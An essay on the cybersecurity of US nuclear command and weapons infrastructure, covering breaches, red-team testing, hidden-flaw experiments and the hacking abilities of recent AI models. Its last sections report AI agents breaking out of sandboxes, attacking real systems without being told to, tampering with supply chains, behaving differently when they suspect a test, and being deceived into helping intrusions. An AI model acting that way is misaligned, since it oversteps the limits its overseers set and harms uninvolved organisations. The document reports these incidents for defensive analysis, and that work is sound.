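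It is not clear who was responsible. Microsoft linked the wider wave of attacks to three Chinese groups, but a source told CSO Online that a Russian group had broken into the Kansas City plant. The security company Resecurity thought both could be true, since Russian criminals may have reused a Chinese exploit after it became public.

The separation between the office and factory networks seems to have held, which supports isolation. But the public evidence consists of official statements, an anonymous source and the specialists' guesses. Even with the separation intact, an intruder in the office network could learn who the suppliers are and how the plant organises its work.

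### What modernisation changes

The United States plans to give up some of its nuclear command's isolation. In 2014 Admiral Cecil Haney, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress that nuclear command was moving from hardwired lines to a national network that uses internet protocols, the common rules machines use to find one another and exchange data. NucleCast, a podcast on nuclear deterrence, calls the goal a digital "network-of-networks". Many more parts of such a network can reach one another, so an intruder who gets into one may be able to move to the next, even if the network is not connected to the public internet.

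There are good reasons to accept this risk. In 2019 General John Hyten, another head of Strategic Command, considered the existing system reliable but doubted that it would still work properly in about ten years. A network can send messages around a destroyed command post, and modern software can check more thoroughly for altered data. Some experts would still rather leave the existing system alone. Hayat Alvi of the US Naval War College told The Record, in a personal capacity, that upgrades invited sabotage, and asked why anyone would change something that had worked for decades.

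Lin accepts that the system needs replacing and objects mainly to how much its users want from the new one. Each extra function requires more code, which creates more places for vulnerabilities and more combinations to test. A new system also lacks the decades of use in which operators could find and fix faults. Lin would first build a simple system with only the functions essential to nuclear command. It might leave out the ability to send bombers new targets in flight, for example. The old and new equipment would then run side by side for a long period while operators compared their outputs. Lin admits this would be expensive and awkward, and expects users will rarely give up a useful function for security.

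Old analogue equipment is not exposed to some modern attacks. But Hays (2026) warns in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, that connecting it to digital components during the transition to digital systems creates weak points where the two meet.

Sharing systems with conventional forces adds connections and users. Hyten said in 2020 that nuclear command would work partly through a planned network linking sensors and weapons across all the military services. This has advantages, since a satellite that detects nuclear missiles can also warn of shorter-range ones. But, as with China's shared systems, an attack meant for conventional forces could also hit nuclear command. Lin also worries that the services that buy the equipment may put conventional needs first, because they mostly fight with conventional weapons.

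Nuclear bombs and warheads themselves currently offer hackers little to attack. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2023) reports that NNSA officials found little information technology at risk in the older designs during preliminary reviews. That finding does not cover the missiles that carry the warheads or the system that commands them. Newer weapons will start to enter service after 2030, and GAO expects that their designs may include more information technology.

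A GAO official told MeriTalk that even an old warhead comes into contact with computers when technicians test or maintain it. The factories have far more computers. The NNSA estimated that its sites could have hundreds of thousands of systems that monitor or control physical equipment, from fire suppression to machines that print polymer parts. The Kansas City site alone had about 46,000 such systems, not counting those that run its buildings.

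### Power, telephones and satellites

Nuclear command also depends on civilian systems that the military doesn't control. In a 2009 GAO survey, 31 of the Defense Department's 34 most critical assets relied mainly on commercial power grids. Over three years, 24 of the 34 lost power at least once, in some cases for up to seven days. The list of assets is secret, so outsiders cannot tell how many belong to nuclear command. Many nuclear command messages also travel over commercial telephone lines and cables.

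The most important satellites are military, and some resist jamming and the effects of nuclear explosions. But their ground stations need electricity and communications too, and a satellite service can fail even if the satellite still works. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems belonging to customers of the American company Viasat, without harming the satellite. People across Europe lost their connections, and a German company lost remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines.

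The core of the nuclear command system is much better protected than these civilian services. Its builders designed it to work during a nuclear war, with hardened equipment, backup power, flying command posts and several independent ways to send an order. Power and telephone companies have to keep prices down and connect to millions of customers, and many manage their equipment remotely. Other nuclear states publish too little to allow a similar comparison.

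Foreign governments have already broken into American civilian systems. In March 2018 the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI reported that Russian government hackers had been targeting energy companies and other infrastructure since at least March 2016. The hackers had entered some energy networks and collected information about industrial control systems. The Justice Department later said that Russian intelligence officers had breached the business network of the Wolf Creek nuclear power plant in Kansas. That network had no direct connection to the plant's controls.

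Chinese hackers seem to have gone further in preparing for sabotage. In February 2024 US agencies announced that a group called Volt Typhoon had got into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, including some on Guam, which has major American military bases. The group had been inside some of these networks for at least five years. Its targets and methods did not fit ordinary spying, so the agencies judged that it wanted to be able to disrupt services in a crisis or war.

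A separate Chinese group, Salt Typhoon, broke into telephone companies. In November 2024 the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA said the hackers had stolen customers' call records and intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. By the end of December, the White House had counted nine American companies among the victims. This looks like espionage, but the hackers could also use such access to learn whom officials call in an emergency.

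Military support systems can be exposed as well. In early 2026 hackers got into Cloud One, an Air Force computing service that handles tasks including logistics, maintenance records and weapons tracking. An unnamed person told the Associated Press that the breach was a minor nuisance and had not affected classified or mission-critical systems.

An attack on civilian services alone would probably not stop a launch order, because the core of the command system has its own power and other ways to communicate. Such an attack could still make it harder for a president to reach advisers or for staff to get to work. A longer outage would also hamper the flying command posts, which Hays notes need working airbases and refuelling. Lin points out that nobody has ever tested the whole nuclear command system under real nuclear conditions, so some weaknesses might appear only in a war.

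## The teams that defend and test the system

Several American organisations look for weaknesses in nuclear command before an intruder or a war exposes them. In 2018 the secretary of defense put the commander of Strategic Command in charge of the whole nuclear command system, including its daily operation and the requirements for new equipment. The Air Force and Navy own much of the system's equipment, and their network staff install patches, manage accounts and read alerts.

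US Cyber Command provides cyber protection teams, military units that search assigned networks for intruders, remove them and strengthen the networks. AI agents can help these teams read logs and code. The weapons laboratories look for flaws in the weapons and their electronics. Red teams, friendly testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses, may come from a laboratory, a military service or a company. Auditors, mainly GAO and the Pentagon's inspector general, check whether everyone else has done what they should.

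Some of these jobs carry more prestige than others. *What Is a Cyber Warrior?* (2021), a history of the American military's computer experts, describes how leaders argued through the 1990s and early 2000s that network operations were a kind of warfighting. Some specialists gained that status, but the Defense Department still does not count others as warfighters.

Other nuclear states presumably have similar teams, but nearly all the known tests and failures are American.

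### One assignment from start to finish

The military does not publish how it checks nuclear networks, but the usual steps of such work are well known. Suppose a cyber protection team has two months to examine the computers that control electricity and cooling at a missile base.

The team begins by mapping every machine, connection, account and outside supplier, then compares the map with the base's own diagrams. It might find a modem that a contractor installed years ago to adjust the cooling from an office in another state. No map covers everything. In a Sandia National Laboratories presentation, *On the Risk of Development-Time Subversion*, Eames (2020) points out that supply networks span the globe and that engineers may know nothing about their distant parts.

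The team then looks for intruders. It records what the network does on an ordinary day and investigates anything unusual, such as a maintenance account that starts copying files at night. If someone has broken in, the team must decide whether to act at once or watch first. If the team throws the intruder out too early, the intruder may come back by a second route that nobody has noticed, but waiting gives the intruder time to do damage. The team also has to keep the cooling running while it works.

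Next, a red team attacks the system. The testers agree with the base beforehand which equipment they must not touch, and try anything dangerous on a copy. In Sandia National Laboratories' *Keep telling yourself*, the laboratory's red team says it looks for uses of a system that its designers never intended, and may turn the system's own security features against it. The team then goes through the attack with the owner, aiming to collect good data about how the system fails rather than to keep score.

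The team's report ranks each flaw by what an attacker could do with it. A flaw that lets someone switch off the cooling ranks higher than one that reveals the staff rota. The report also has to reach the people who can fix the flaws, which does not always happen. The Pentagon's inspector general audited five Air Force installations with critical infrastructure and found that nobody had told most owners of control systems about flaws they could have fixed, according to MeriTalk.

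The owner can patch a flaw, or instead disconnect the machine or change a procedure. All five installations in the audit lacked people with enough expertise, so some known flaws remained unresolved. Officials elsewhere did not address some high-risk flaws because they had misunderstood what the assessments covered.

Finally, the red team repeats its attack, because a repair can fail or cause a new fault. The inspector general recommended that the Air Force develop a process for verifying repairs, and the Air Force agreed.

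### What auditors have found

GAO published a review of the cybersecurity of new weapon systems in October 2018, based on tests the Defense Department ran between 2012 and 2017. Testers took control of systems with fairly simple tools and largely escaped notice, partly because of poor passwords and unencrypted communications. One programme had corrected only one of the 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment. GAO did not name any weapons in the review but confirmed that it included nuclear ones, according to Borja (2020). Outsiders can't tell which nuclear systems the testers attacked or how those systems performed.

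In September 2022 GAO reported on how the NNSA, the weapons agency, manages cyber risks, without trying to break into its systems. The auditors looked for six basic practices, such as assigning responsibility for cyber risks and monitoring them continuously. For its ordinary office and design computers, the agency had fully adopted four of the six, and its contractors had adopted three. It had not fully adopted any of them for factory equipment and building controls. For computers inside the weapons or in contact with them, it had adopted most of the practices but had no strategy for managing the risks.

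GAO now lists all nine of its recommendations as implemented, most of them through directives and plans that the NNSA issued by September 2024. These were real improvements, but mostly to planning documents, which could hardly have prevented the SharePoint breach of July 2025.

The DoD Office of Inspector General is auditing how effectively the department has reduced cybersecurity risks to "high-risk" nuclear command systems, according to its *Project Announcement* (2026), dated 12 January. The public may never learn much about the results. In June 2025, the same office finished a related review, the *Evaluation of DoD's Ability to Maintain Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* after a nuclear attack, but classified all of it, and no redacted version is available.

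Such an audit has long been needed. In 2014 Blair, in *Mad Fiction*, cited a warning from the Defense Science Board, a group of experts who advise the Pentagon, that nobody had fully assessed how vulnerable nuclear command was to cyberattack. Seven years later, *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* described senior officials as somewhat aware of the problem, but found that repairs lagged far behind their awareness. The 2018 review and the Air Force audit found the same gap.

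### Malfunctions, weaknesses and attacks

In 2010, a malfunction cut off contact with 50 missiles. The Air Force quickly found the loose circuit card, and officials saw no reason to suspect an attack. But the missile crews could not know this while it was happening. Blair wrote in *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked* (2017), a New York Times article reprinted by Asharq Al-Awsat, that for all the crews knew, someone had started a launch countdown on all 50.

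Blair wrote that the outage lasted nearly an hour and that the crews could not have fired the missiles even if the president had ordered it. Heeley, in the podcast episode *Can You Hack a Nuke?*, says it lasted 45 minutes and reports that officials said backup systems could still have launched them. Both claims about launching may be true, since an aircraft can launch the missiles when the underground crews cannot. Heeley also mentions some evidence that the same fault had taken missiles offline before.

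President Obama ordered investigators to look for similar problems, and this second inquiry found exploitable weaknesses. Officials involved told Blair that the missile silos had internet connections through which hackers could have shut down the missiles' guidance systems, which would have taken days or weeks to repair. If they were right, the missile force was less isolated than many officers believed. The weakness threatened the "always" half of the always/never requirement, though Blair did not report that anyone had exploited it.

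Blair's other example was a threat to the "never" half. In the 1990s, a highly classified Pentagon investigation found that hackers could take over a radio transmitter in Maine, the main one used to send launch orders to missile submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy responded by changing its procedures. Blair said in 2014 that crews would no longer immediately carry out an unexpected launch order. In 2017 he described the rule more strictly, as a ban on accepting such an order without confirmation from a second source.

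A false order would still have needed valid codes, but the Navy evidently did not want to rely on the codes alone. The Air Force's missile crews received no such instruction because they might have lost their missiles if they delayed during a surprise attack, whereas a hidden submarine can usually wait safely. Blair learned of the discovery from interviews with military officials, and outsiders cannot check his account against the classified investigation. It fits reports that submarine captains would seek confirmation of an order that seemed out of place.

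Outsiders often have to rely on a government's word about what went wrong. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed missile into Pakistan and said nothing for two days. It first blamed a technical fault and then human error, and Pakistan could do little to check either explanation.

### Gosler's hidden flaws

James Gosler showed at Sandia in the 1980s that sabotage can be hard to find even in a small program that experts are free to take apart. His work there included developing ways to attack nuclear weapon systems so that the United States could find the weaknesses first, according to the Defense Science Board's official biography, *James (Jim) Gosler*.

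In 1985 Gosler persuaded Sandia to sponsor Chaperon, a study of whether anyone could design a truly secure program, and whether a saboteur could hide a flaw in a program that even a detailed investigation would miss. Sandia divided its experts into subverters, who planted flaws, and evaluators, who knew the program had been sabotaged and had to find out how.

Gosler planted two flaws. One included a few lines of text from Zork, a popular computer game, and Gosler was sure colleagues would spot it quickly. The evaluators searched for months, found neither flaw and finally demanded the answer. Gosler needed three eight-hour briefings to explain the harder one.

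Sandia then ran the test again with a different subverter. About 100 engineers spent weeks or months looking for the new flaw. Several came close, but only Gosler found it.

The results reached the National Security Agency. Its senior computer scientist, Robert Morris, told Gosler that he would have complete confidence in a program of up to 10,000 lines and none in one of more than 100,000. Gosler then produced the harder of the two Chaperon flaws, in a program of fewer than 3,000 lines. A group of the agency's best specialists could not find it, and they could not reproduce the sabotage even after Gosler pointed it out.

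These details come largely from Gosler and former colleagues, who were recalling secret work decades later. The evaluators had only 1980s tools, and today's AI models might do much better on 3,000 lines of code. But modern military programs are far longer. The F-35 fighter's onboard software has more than eight million lines.

### Why testing cannot prove a system safe

A system that passes its tests may still have flaws. *The National Need for Software Understanding* (Ghormley, 2024), a talk by a senior Sandia scientist, explains why by comparing software with a shelf. A shelf that holds 10 pounds and 50 pounds will hold any weight in between. But a program that works correctly when someone enters 2 or 4 may still fail on 3, because a programmer or a saboteur can write a separate instruction for that number alone.

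Testers also cannot try every possible input. Epifanovskaya (2022), in *When Software Bugs Go Nuclear*, gives the example of a program that takes four numbers, each with 2<sup>32</sup> possible values. That makes 2<sup>128</sup> combinations, and trying 1,000 a second would take about 10<sup>28</sup> years, far longer than the age of the universe.

Random sampling helps less than one might hope, because the standards for nuclear weapons are so strict. Under American rules, the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion must be no more than one in a billion in routine conditions and one in a million in abnormal ones, such as a fire. Suppose the chance of a dangerous failure is *p* on each independent test. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is

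(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

which is close to *e*<sup>−*pn*</sup> when *p* is small. For this to fall to 5%, *pn* has to be about 3. Testers who want to be 95% confident that *p* is below one in a billion would therefore need about three billion tests without a failure. At one test per second, that would take 95 years.

Even then, the result would apply only to accidents. An attacker chooses inputs deliberately and may spend months looking for a combination that testers are unlikely to try.

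A malicious program may also do nothing harmful until the test is over. Epifanovskaya says that WannaCry, a ransomware program that spread around the world in 2017, checked for signs that it was in a test environment and did nothing if it found them. A program hidden in a nuclear weapon could detect similar signs. For most flight tests, engineers remove the nuclear explosive and add instruments, which changes the wiring. A few test weapons keep the normal wiring, but they return no data on how the warhead performed.

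Epifanovskaya would build the instruments permanently into every weapon, so that a malicious program could not distinguish a test weapon from a real one. Her other main proposal is to write weapon software so that engineers can use formal verification, a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. She accepts that weapons will keep using software, because new bombers communicate with them digitally and engineers can change code much faster than they can make a new chip.

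Older software and commercial products are a bigger problem because nobody designed them for this kind of analysis. In a Sandia report, *The National Need for Software Understanding*, Ghormley, Amon and colleagues (2025) conclude that confidence in software for national security rests largely on "unsubstantiated assumption". They are more hopeful about the future, noting that most specialists at a 2023 government workshop thought methods for analysing software could become 10 to 100 times better, and blamed the slow progress mainly on a lack of money and poor coordination.

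### Estimating the flaws nobody has found

Defenders can sometimes estimate how many flaws they have missed with the method biologists use to count fish in a lake. The biologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back and see how many of the next catch have marks.

Suppose two red teams examine the same program without talking to each other. Team A finds 20 flaws and team B finds 15, and five flaws appear on both lists. Team B found five of team A's 20, or a quarter. If team B is equally good at finding all the other flaws, its 15 must be about a quarter of the total, which makes about 60. In general, if the teams find *a* and *b* flaws and have *c* in common, the estimated total is

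*N* ≈ *ab*/*c* = (20 × 15)/5 = 60

Together the teams have found 20 + 15 − 5 = 30 different flaws, so about 30 remain unseen.

The estimate is rough when the overlap is small. The estimate would be 75 with four flaws in common and 50 with six.

It also assumes that the teams' searches are independent, meaning that a flaw team A has found is no more likely than any other to turn up on team B's list. This is rarely quite true. Both teams will find the easy flaws, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Suppose the program also contains 40 flaws that neither team's methods could detect. Neither list would change, so the estimate would still be 60, although the real total was 100. Gosler's flaws would have been of this kind. Two teams that rely on the same AI model may also miss the same flaws. If the teams divide the program between them, they will find few flaws in common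 and the estimate will be too high.

Testers can also plant flaws and count how many the searchers find. In 2016 researchers at New York University and elsewhere presented LAVA, a program that can add flaws to software by the hundreds of thousands. ScienceBlog reports that many popular flaw-finding tools detected only 2% of them. Tools have improved greatly since then, but the method is still useful for measuring them. However, artificial flaws may be easier or harder to find than real ones, and a skilled saboteur would try to plant flaws that are much harder to find.

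None of these numbers measures how dangerous the remaining flaws are. Thirty flaws that can only crash a display may matter less than one that lets an intruder alter a warning.

### Fail-safe reviews

Most tests examine one system at a time, but a fail-safe review covers a country's nuclear weapons and the systems around them together, to find ways someone could use the weapons by accident, by mistake or without authority. The United States carried out such a review in the early 1990s, and in December 2021 Congress required another. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear risks, wants every nuclear state to have independent people conduct these reviews periodically.

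In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative argued for extending the fail-safe reviews to AI. Williams thinks the question governments usually discuss, whether a human will keep control of the launch decision, is too narrow because AI is already entering intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support. A president might make the final choice alone but base it on an assessment that an AI wrote, with too little time to question it.

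Williams doubts that AI mostly behaves as its designers intended or that engineers can test it adequately. Earlier reviewers could assume both about equipment. Too few people can do the work, because AI developers generally do not understand nuclear operations and many nuclear officials do not understand advanced AI.

The case for including AI in reviews of nuclear command systems is strong, because reviewers cannot judge the risk of a mistaken launch if they ignore a tool that shapes what leaders believe. In a useful review, the reviewers would first list every place where AI affects a warning or a decision, including places outside the command system. They would then ask what happens if the AI is wrong or an intruder has altered its data, and whether the staff could still do the job without the AI.

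Timing is a harder problem. A review of a radar remains useful for years because the radar may stay in service for decades. But developers replace AI models every few months, and a new version can make different mistakes from the one reviewers tested. An occasional review would therefore need a rule that nobody may change an AI tool in the nuclear system without retesting it, which would slow down improvements, including security patches.

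Fail-safe reviews also depend on each government's willingness to examine itself. A country can conduct one without revealing its secrets or waiting for a treaty, so reviews are practical even when relations between nuclear powers are bad. But its rivals would have to take the results on trust, and would remain exposed to any weakness it missed or chose not to fix.

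## What AI attackers have been shown to do

AI can contribute to an intrusion to three degrees. A human hacker may ask a chatbot for advice and then do all the work. A person may choose the target and leave most of the steps to an AI agent, checking on it now and then. Or an agent may attack something without being told to. A chatbot that only gives advice is not an AI attacker, because the hacker still has to understand the answers and act on them at human speed. An agent removes that limit, and one person can run many agents at once.

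### Finding flaws and turning them into exploits

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it released only to selected companies and open-source developers because it was so good at hacking. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser when a user asked it to. This ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning rather than specific training, so other companies' models were likely to acquire it too.

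The biggest change was in exploiting flaws. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs programs on web pages, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits and partly succeeded 29 more times.

Another test covered about 1,000 open-source projects, with one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 places where a program takes in data. Mythos Preview gained complete control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 gained complete control of none. Mythos Preview's success rate of about one in 700 is low, but that hardly matters when attempts are cheap and nobody is watching for them.

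Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The flaw would let a remote attacker crash a machine repeatedly, but not control it. The search took 1,000 runs, cost less than $20,000, and turned up several dozen other problems. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

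The model found a flaw in a program that keeps different customers' work separate on shared computers, but could not build a working attack with it. Carlini and colleagues also say they found thousands of other serious flaws, but outsiders could not check most of them because more than 99% were still unpatched at the time of writing. Contractors Anthropic hired reviewed 198 of the flaw reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases.

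Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos to find a way into a program overnight and had a working exploit the next morning. Krishnan (2026), in *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb*, argues that Mythos has removed the barrier between state hackers and everyone else. That may be true for attacks on ordinary companies, but it goes too far for nuclear command, where an attacker also needs secret specifications and access to the systems.

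A patch can help attackers as well as defenders, because it reveals the flaw it fixes. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 21 patched flaws in the core of Windows. The model could crash the machine with 18 of them and built eight exploits, the slowest in about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). All eight gave an ordinary user full control of the computer, and the model built them without the source code, the human-readable text of a program. Anthropic found that its public models could also build exploits, though fewer, when it switched off their safeguards. Operators of critical systems often have to spend weeks testing a patch before installing it, and their systems are exposed throughout that time.

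### Simulated company and industrial networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated networks in which an agent has to complete a whole attack rather than just break one program. One of these, "The Last Ones", simulates a company's network and has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the entire network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

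AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. AISI gives no price, but Anthropic's current Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). At those rates, an attempt that used all 100 million tokens would cost between $800 and $4,000. If three in ten such attempts succeeded, each takeover would cost an average of about $2,700 to $13,300.

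The second network, "Cooling Tower", imitates an industrial site. Mythos Preview failed to solve it at first, but it got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in later tests, a newer version of the same model solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten.

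Ten attempts are too few to distinguish models of similar ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, and AISI later put the figure at three. A model with a true success rate of 30% would score two or fewer about 38% of the time, so the difference could easily be luck. It would score six or more only about 5% of the time, so the newer Mythos Preview's improvement is harder to attribute to luck.

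AISI also measures progress by the longest task, in hours of an expert's time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. If that length doubles every *d* months, it grows in a year by a factor of

2<sup>12/*d*</sup>

In November 2025 AISI estimated *d* at eight months, or growth of about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or almost six times a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt, though they take experts at least eight hours, so the tests were too easy to measure the limit of its ability. Six tasks are a small sample, and AISI warns that the trend need not continue.

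AISI gave the models access to both simulated networks from the start. Nobody was defending the networks, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Access to such abilities is spreading. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so its maker cannot watch for misuse or cut off a hacker. AISI found that open-weight models trailed the best models in its cyber tests by six to ten months in 2025, and by less in early 2026. It cautioned that they might take longer to match the later jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

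### The newest models

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 to organisations it had vetted. In a test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, the model rediscovered 89.6%, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 without its safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A model might remember a published flaw, which is why Carlini and colleagues had preferred to test for undiscovered ones. Better evidence comes from a Mozilla engineer, who said Mythos 5.2 did roughly twice as well as Mythos 5.1 at finding flaws in Firefox, even though earlier models had left fewer and subtler ones to find. According to Mediasat, however, Mythos 5.2 was about level with Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's other cyber tests.

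OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, also from November, is a version of GPT-6 Astra with extra training in security work. OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high severity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). They also developed exploits for 948 flaws in the core of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* adds that 588 of those had been unknown.

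In another of OpenAI's tests, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other models broke out of virtual environments, which use software to isolate part of a computer, and ran code on the computer outside. Unlike an air gap, this isolation depends on software, which can contain exploitable mistakes like any other program.

Both companies report results on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a flaw that the testers have already pointed out. GPT-6 Cyber succeeded on 48.5% of the tasks, up from 32.1% for its predecessor. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of 869, or about 39%. The companies may have run the test differently, and some tasks are impossible, so these results do not establish that GPT-6 Cyber is the better attacker.

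The companies also describe the danger differently. OpenAI raised its cybersecurity risk rating from "High" for earlier models to "Critical" for GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic maintains that Mythos 5.2 cannot run a cyber operation entirely on its own, which would include inventing new methods and adapting to stay inside a network. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has not said what result would change its mind. The objection is fair, since the scores keep rising and nobody outside the company can tell how far they are from such a result.

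Dragos, an industrial security company, ran the test closest to critical infrastructure. It put an advanced model on a mock power plant network and gave the model almost no information. The model identified which machines belonged to the industrial equipment and found two zero-days in obscure software that engineers use to manage protective relays, the devices that cut the power when something goes wrong. The flaws exposed the relays' settings, but Dragos did not report that the model had cut any power.

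### Intrusions into real networks

The first large espionage campaign in which AI did most of the work became public in November 2025. Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in only a few times per attempt, according to BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025). The AI could make thousands of requests per second.

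The hackers got into only a small number of the targets. Claude sometimes made things up, including passwords. The hackers also used a commercial service whose owner, Anthropic, could see what they were doing. Anthropic detected them in mid-September and investigated for ten days. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, the model's developer could not have watched them this way.

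The hackers persuaded Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing. In August 2026, hackers used a similar deception to get the coding agent Cursor to help them attack seven companies. Defenders cannot rely on a model to refuse, because it often cannot tell whether the person giving it instructions has permission to test the system.

Attacks increased sharply in the autumn of 2026, and security specialists called the worst month "Black October". BolNews' *Canada says hackers using AI tools breached government networks* reports that Reuters surveyed 16 companies that respond to or insure against intrusions, and many had seen 30% to 100% more breaches than a year earlier. One criminal gang told a victim who wanted to pay a ransom that it was "too busy currently". These figures count all attacks, so they do not measure how much of the increase AI caused.

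The European Commission detected an intrusion on 22 October and later described it as an AI-generated campaign. The Commission shut down several applications and had restored most of them by 19 November. The attackers reportedly used a free tool that lets an AI model run most of an attack (Help Net Security, *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack*, 2026). Microsoft has since found hackers linked to China and North Korea using the same tool, including Salt Typhoon, the group that broke into American telephone companies. In late November, Italy and Switzerland warned of autonomous AI attacks on organisations that run critical infrastructure. The same week, an attack forced Britain's welfare and pensions department to take some services offline, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI tools had made the attack possible (WXXI News, *Canadian government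 detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack*, 2026).

On 25 November, Canada discovered that hackers had broken into the online system it uses to issue export permits, including permits for military goods. The breach affected 4,600 people or organisations and 125,000 documents, according to BetaKit's *AI-assisted cyberattack breached Canada’s military export system, government says*. The government has not named the attackers. Officials said that many of the methods and flaws were well known, but that AI helped attackers find and use them more quickly. Ordinary precautions such as prompt patching can still stop AI attackers that rely on well-known methods and flaws.

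American agencies have also reported or investigated intrusions into systems including an FBI database of warrants and criminal records, a system for paying farmers, and a platform on which the CIA and other agencies search public information. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence said of the last case that "critical capabilities or classified systems were not disrupted". *NATO cyberdefense spending rises 10X as AI threats grow, official says* (Konkel and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that attackers used AI in recent breaches of American and Canadian systems. Public accounts rarely specify what the AI did in the American cases. Some of the reports, including one about the National Security Agency, rest on anonymous sources, and Hindustan Times' *Canada detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack, warns public websites may go offline* notes that the agencies had not confirmed them.

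Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, NATO's assistant secretary general for cybersecurity, said in December that years could once pass between the discovery of a flaw and an attack that used it. AI could cut this gap to hours or even minutes, according to UNN's *NATO engages OpenAI and Microsoft amid cyber threats from Russia and China*. The Windows experiment suggests that hours are already realistic when a patch reveals the flaw.

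### Attacks that nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to.

In a test, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, leaving its internet access on and running it without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default. Anthropic later raised its estimate of the risk that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe from "very low" to "low", partly because of such incidents. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, tampered with other people's software supply chains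 without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

In these cases people had given the agents a hacking task, and the agents went further than they should have. An agent that started hacking in the middle of unrelated work would be more alarming. According to BetaKit, in early October the research company Transluce warned Canada of what looked like an attempt by an AI system to break into the national library and archives. It isn't clear from BetaKit's account whether a person was behind the attempt, so this case is harder to classify.

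The newest models behave better in these tests. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weak enclosure, and a model could solve most of them only by getting out. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the enclosure in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than any other recent Claude model to suspect that it was being tested, and Anthropic admits that this makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

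OpenAI placed a tempting target outside the permitted area, and GPT-6 Cyber left it alone in 99.93% of runs. At that rate, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 independent runs would be about 50% (1 − 0.9993<sup>1000</sup>), and companies run far more agents than that. OpenAI recorded no violations when it added the safety instructions it gives the model in normal use.

### How far the results carry over to nuclear command

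No public account of these intrusions describes one that reached a nuclear command system. This is only weak evidence that none has, because a government would probably classify such an event. The Pentagon, for example, took about two years to disclose the memory-stick infection of 2008.

The most important difference between the tests and nuclear command is network access. AISI's agents started inside the network, and the hackers behind the real intrusions could reach their targets over the internet. An agent reacts to what it finds, and the most capable models run in data centres, so an agent using one needs a connection between the data centre and the target. An air gap removes that connection. An AI could still help people write a malicious program for someone to carry across the gap, but the program would then have to operate without outside guidance, as Stuxnet did. An attacker might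 include a smaller AI model, which the missile force's 1970s IBM computer could not run but a modern server might. The air gap therefore gives real protection against AI attackers, though modernisation may weaken it.

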